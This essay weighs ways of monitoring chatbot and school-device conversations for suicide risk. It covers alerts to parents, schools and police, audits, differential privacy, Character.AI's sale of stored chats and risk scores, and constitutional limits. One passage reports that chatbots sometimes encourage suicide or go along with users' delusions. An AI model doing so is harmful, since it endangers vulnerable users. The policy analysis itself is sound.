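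| A school, through a vendor | A classifier, sometimes vendor reviewers, then school staff | School officials | In Vancouver, Washington, alerts often told families something new | Officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of alerts |
| Police | A classifier, company reviewers, then officers | Police | Officers can reach a home when school staff are asleep | Police jailed a 13-year-old over a joke |
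| Outside audit | Independent clinicians read a sample without names | A regulator and the public, in totals | Verdicts on Lawrence's alerts revealed how many were false | Districts that released records exposed students' identities |

The first design, a banner with a hotline number, should also come first in practice because its false alarms do so little harm. But people can ignore the number, and some of those in most danger will. A stronger design has to do better than the banner to be worth using.

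In the earlier break-even example, the chatbot's conversation alone protected 10 of 100 people at risk. Suppose a banner frightens nobody away, appears for 50 of them and protects two more, for a total of 12. If an alert to parents silences 20 people, the conversation protects only eight, so the alert has to protect another four of the 40 people it correctly flags to match the banner. That is 10% of them, twice the share needed when the alternative was no monitoring.

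Letting adults choose a contact in advance probably discourages fewer people from speaking openly, since anyone who objects can decline. It also avoids one of the worst failures in Lawrence, where the software sent a student's plea for help to administrators instead of the teacher the student had picked. But it doesn't help people who have nobody to name, and chatbots attract such people. The contact may also not know what to do when an alert arrives in the middle of the night, so the alert should include instructions and a number to call.

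Alerts to parents are harder to judge, because teenagers don't choose their parents. Leaving out the transcript protects the privacy of a teenager who has written about being gay as well as about wanting to die, but it also leaves the parent unable to tell whether the teenager is in crisis or writing fiction. An alert could give the time and the type of concern without quoting the conversation. Teenagers could also name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school nurse, for cases where a parent is the danger. The tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts suggest that delivery delays need fixing before these refinements are made.

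Somebody at a school can talk to the student the next day, but the school can often punish the student too. Sending alerts to a safeguarding lead, as England does, is better than sending them to whichever administrator is listed. Even so, this design covers the least of the private conversations where people confide most, and it intrudes most on students who own no computer besides the school's.

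Police referral makes sense mainly when someone else's life is in danger or a person may die within hours. Even under OpenAI's looser criteria, officers would usually be relying on reviewers who have never met the user. Less urgent cases could go to a threat assessment team instead.

Unlike the other five measures, the outside audit protects nobody directly, but they all need it. It also intrudes little on privacy. An auditor who read 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations could estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Estimating sensitivity would require reading far more, perhaps 20,000 random conversations, but if 100 million people had one conversation each, any given person would have a one in 5,000 chance of being in the sample.

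Removing names doesn't make those conversations anonymous. The usual American standard for health records removes 18 kinds of identifier, and Hanson warns that this can destroy context a reader needs, while leaving the context in may let somebody recognise the writer. Auditors could work on the company's premises, where they can read the text but not copy it. They would sometimes find a person in danger whom the monitor had missed. They couldn't help that person unless the company kept a key linking the conversation to an account, but using the key would make the audit another way of reporting users. Whoever sets up the audit should decide beforehand whether conversations can be traced, and tell users. A sensible compromise would be to trace a conversation only if it shows that somebody may die soon, and then only to offer help in the chat.

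### Ways to reveal less

A monitor can run on the user's phone or laptop and send nothing out unless it finds a danger. This does little to keep messages from the chatbot company, which normally receives them in order to reply. It helps more with parents' apps and school vendors, which would no longer need to copy everything a child types to their servers.

The classifier would have to be small enough to run on a cheap school laptop, so it would probably judge context less well than a large model in a data centre. If the text never leaves the device, no reviewer can check a flag either. In the worked example for a school district, about seven alerts in ten would then be false instead of two in ten. Sending a reviewer only the flagged passage and the messages around it would prevent many of those extra false alerts. The reviewer could see that a passage came from an essay about a novel, but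 could not see a student's decline over several months.

Deleting conversations quickly limits what a thief, a court or a new owner can obtain. But if a company deletes them after 30 days, its monitor can't compare a user's recent conversations with those from months earlier. Eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and the attack. Deletion also removes evidence that a user would need to appeal a ban or investigators would need to find out who ignored a warning.

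A company could reconcile these aims by keeping a few records for a fixed time and deleting the rest. When a social media company removes a post for inciting violence, Bill C-34 would require it to preserve the post for one year and then, in most cases, destroy it. The bill's chapter on chatbots has no equivalent requirement. A company could also replace old conversations with a short summary or a risk score, which takes up less room and reveals fewer details but is still a mental health record.

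*Aggregate analysis* publishes only totals and does not try to identify individuals. Totals can still expose someone in a small group, so statisticians add random noise. The strictest version, *differential privacy*, guarantees that including one more person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a count in which each person appears at most once, noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough.

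With ε at 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most about 11%, and the average error in the count is 10 people. That error hardly matters if 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, but it would make the published number useless for a school where five students do. The method can't identify which student needs help, but it suits a company measuring trends across its users or testing whether disclosures fall after it announces police referrals.

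### Character.AI's stored conversations

Any record a company keeps may eventually reach people the user never agreed to share it with. This happened in Vancouver because of a mistake with links, and it may happen with Character.AI if a court approves it.

Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, and users may talk with the same character for months (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and sought buyers for its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the proposed sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists.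 In a test by consumer groups, one such character promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

The sale also included the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. These scores matter most for monitoring because monitoring created them. They would let a buyer sort millions of accounts in seconds, without having to read transcripts to learn who was suicidal. Some of the scores are presumably classifier mistakes, and someone wrongly flagged over a horror story may never learn that the score exists.

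The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. A Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, and the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A draft sales contract then left out all nine data conditions the states had set, Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, objecting that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

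On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied selling data to a data buyer and said that the new owner would run the service, so users could keep their characters and chat histories. It also said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. As of December 5, the sale needed court approval, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8.

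The company has a point about continuity, since many users would be upset to lose months of conversation. Excluding minors is also an improvement, though it works only for those whose age the company knows. But roughly 19 million accounts would remain, and continuity isn't a reason for a new owner to inherit old risk scores without asking anyone. Keeping a score for someone who left two years ago protects nobody, though a current score may help protect a user who stays.

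Character.AI kept conversations mainly because its product depends on them, so a ban on monitoring would not have prevented this dispute. But monitoring made the archive more sensitive. Companies could reduce that risk by deleting a flag when a reviewer dismisses it, letting scores expire, and promising in their contracts to destroy monitoring records if they go out of business. School districts should ask their vendors for the same promise, since three of the monitoring companies that researchers considered for the 2024 census of the industry had already closed.

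### What the Constitution covers

The attorneys general relied on consumer protection law in the Character.AI case. The US Constitution would have been little use to them, because it mostly restricts governments, not private companies. A public school district is part of the government, so students can challenge its monitoring more directly.

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025 over its use of Gaggle. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* reports that they accused the district of violating their First Amendment right to free speech and of searching everyone's files without suspecting anyone. They also alleged that Gaggle removed student artwork and intercepted messages in which students sought help from teachers, counsellors and parents. They asked for damages and a court order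 permanently barring the district from using Gaggle.

The search claim is difficult to judge because the Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court gives schools more freedom to search than it gives the police. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Court let school officials search a student on reasonable suspicion, without a warrant. In *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), it allowed random drug tests of school athletes without individual suspicion.

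A district could argue that preventing suicide is at least as urgent as preventing drug use. Students could answer that athletes choose to play, that a drug test checks for a few substances while monitoring software scans everything, and that the school in the drug case did not give results to the police. Lawrence sent them 18 flagged incidents. A court might therefore accept a narrow system that alerts only counsellors and reject one that also serves discipline and law enforcement.

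None of this stops OpenAI from scanning its own service. But courts may treat a private company as part of the government when it acts on the government's behalf, which could cover a vendor hired by a public school. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required or encouraged them. If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan for threats and report them to the police, users could similarly argue that each scan was a government search. That argument is weaker against California's law because the state receives only totals.

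Public bodies also have to disclose records that private companies can generally withhold. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, sued for records of how the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas monitors student laptops. The district had refused to release the keywords and websites it monitors or blocks, saying this would expose its network to security threats. The Institute replied that the district had given no basis for this fear. Publishing the list would help students avoid monitored words, which is a reasonable worry about detection, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone break into a network.

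The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that take certain federal funds to have a policy of monitoring minors online, but it explicitly does not require tracking the internet use of any identifiable person. Districts that buy software that reports students by name do so by choice. Lightspeed Systems was therefore only partly right when it responded to the Institute's criticism by saying that federal law requires schools to monitor activity on their devices.

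Nobody can send OpenAI or Character.AI a records request like the one that revealed Lawrence's false alarms. If legislators want outsiders to know how well chatbot monitors work, they will have to require companies to publish the figures. California dropped the part of its bill that came closest to requiring this.

### The case for wider monitoring

Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. The company's computers already process every word, so if the company refuses to look for danger, nobody acts on what the user wrote and the conversation is no more private from the company. Most people would think badly of a friend who read the same words and did nothing.

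If suicide is as common among ChatGPT's 900 million users as in the general population, about 90,000 of them die by suicide each year. Monitoring that prevented only 1% of those deaths would save about 900 people a year. A system could do this while being wrong about most of the people it flagged, if it responded to them gently.

Chatbots can also endanger users themselves by encouraging suicide or going along with a delusion, often when no one else can see the conversation. A monitor that reads the chatbot's replies can catch this even if the user would never ask for help, and an independent monitoring company has less reason to overlook it than the chatbot's maker. On this argument, the need is greatest in small companion apps that have no serious monitoring, and the failures of school software are a reason to build better monitors with milder responses.

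### The case against

People can speak freely to a chatbot because they expect no consequences. To reach the few people in immediate danger, monitoring puts that freedom at risk for everyone who confides in a chatbot. People who stop talking don't appear in the company's figures, and they may be the ones in most danger. If monitoring made suicide 1% more common by discouraging people from talking, it would cause the same 900 deaths a year, and nobody would trace them to the monitoring.

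Schools have used monitoring software for more than a decade, but no independent study has shown that it prevents deaths. Its harms, including the exposure of private writing and police visits to students' homes, are much better documented. Better classifiers will reduce the mistakes, but a correct alert can still reach a hostile parent.

Systems for reading private conversations also tend to acquire new uses. School vendors began by looking for threats and self-harm, and now offer transcripts to check for cheating. Some students report that monitoring led immigration officials to contact them or a classmate. A government that wanted to find people who had discussed abortion or a protest could ask a chatbot company to change what its classifier looks for, which is far easier than building a new system. Promises to limit how monitoring is used last only as long as the company and the law behind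 them, as Character.AI's users have found.

This argument is strongest against monitors that identify users to someone else, and much weaker against a banner that leaves no record. Supporters of monitoring can accept most of the argument and still want the banner. The two sides mainly disagree about whether alerts to other people would prevent more deaths than they cause.

Counting deaths can't realistically settle this. A trial would need about 1.6 billion people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change in suicides, up or down. If hospital visits for self-harm were 30 times as common as suicides, about 52 million people in each group would be enough in theory, and ChatGPT has many more users than that. OpenAI could introduce a new kind of alert in some regions before others and compare total hospital visits, without linking any conversation to a medical record.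 It would need more people if rates varied between regions for other reasons, but it has to introduce each new alert somewhere first anyway.
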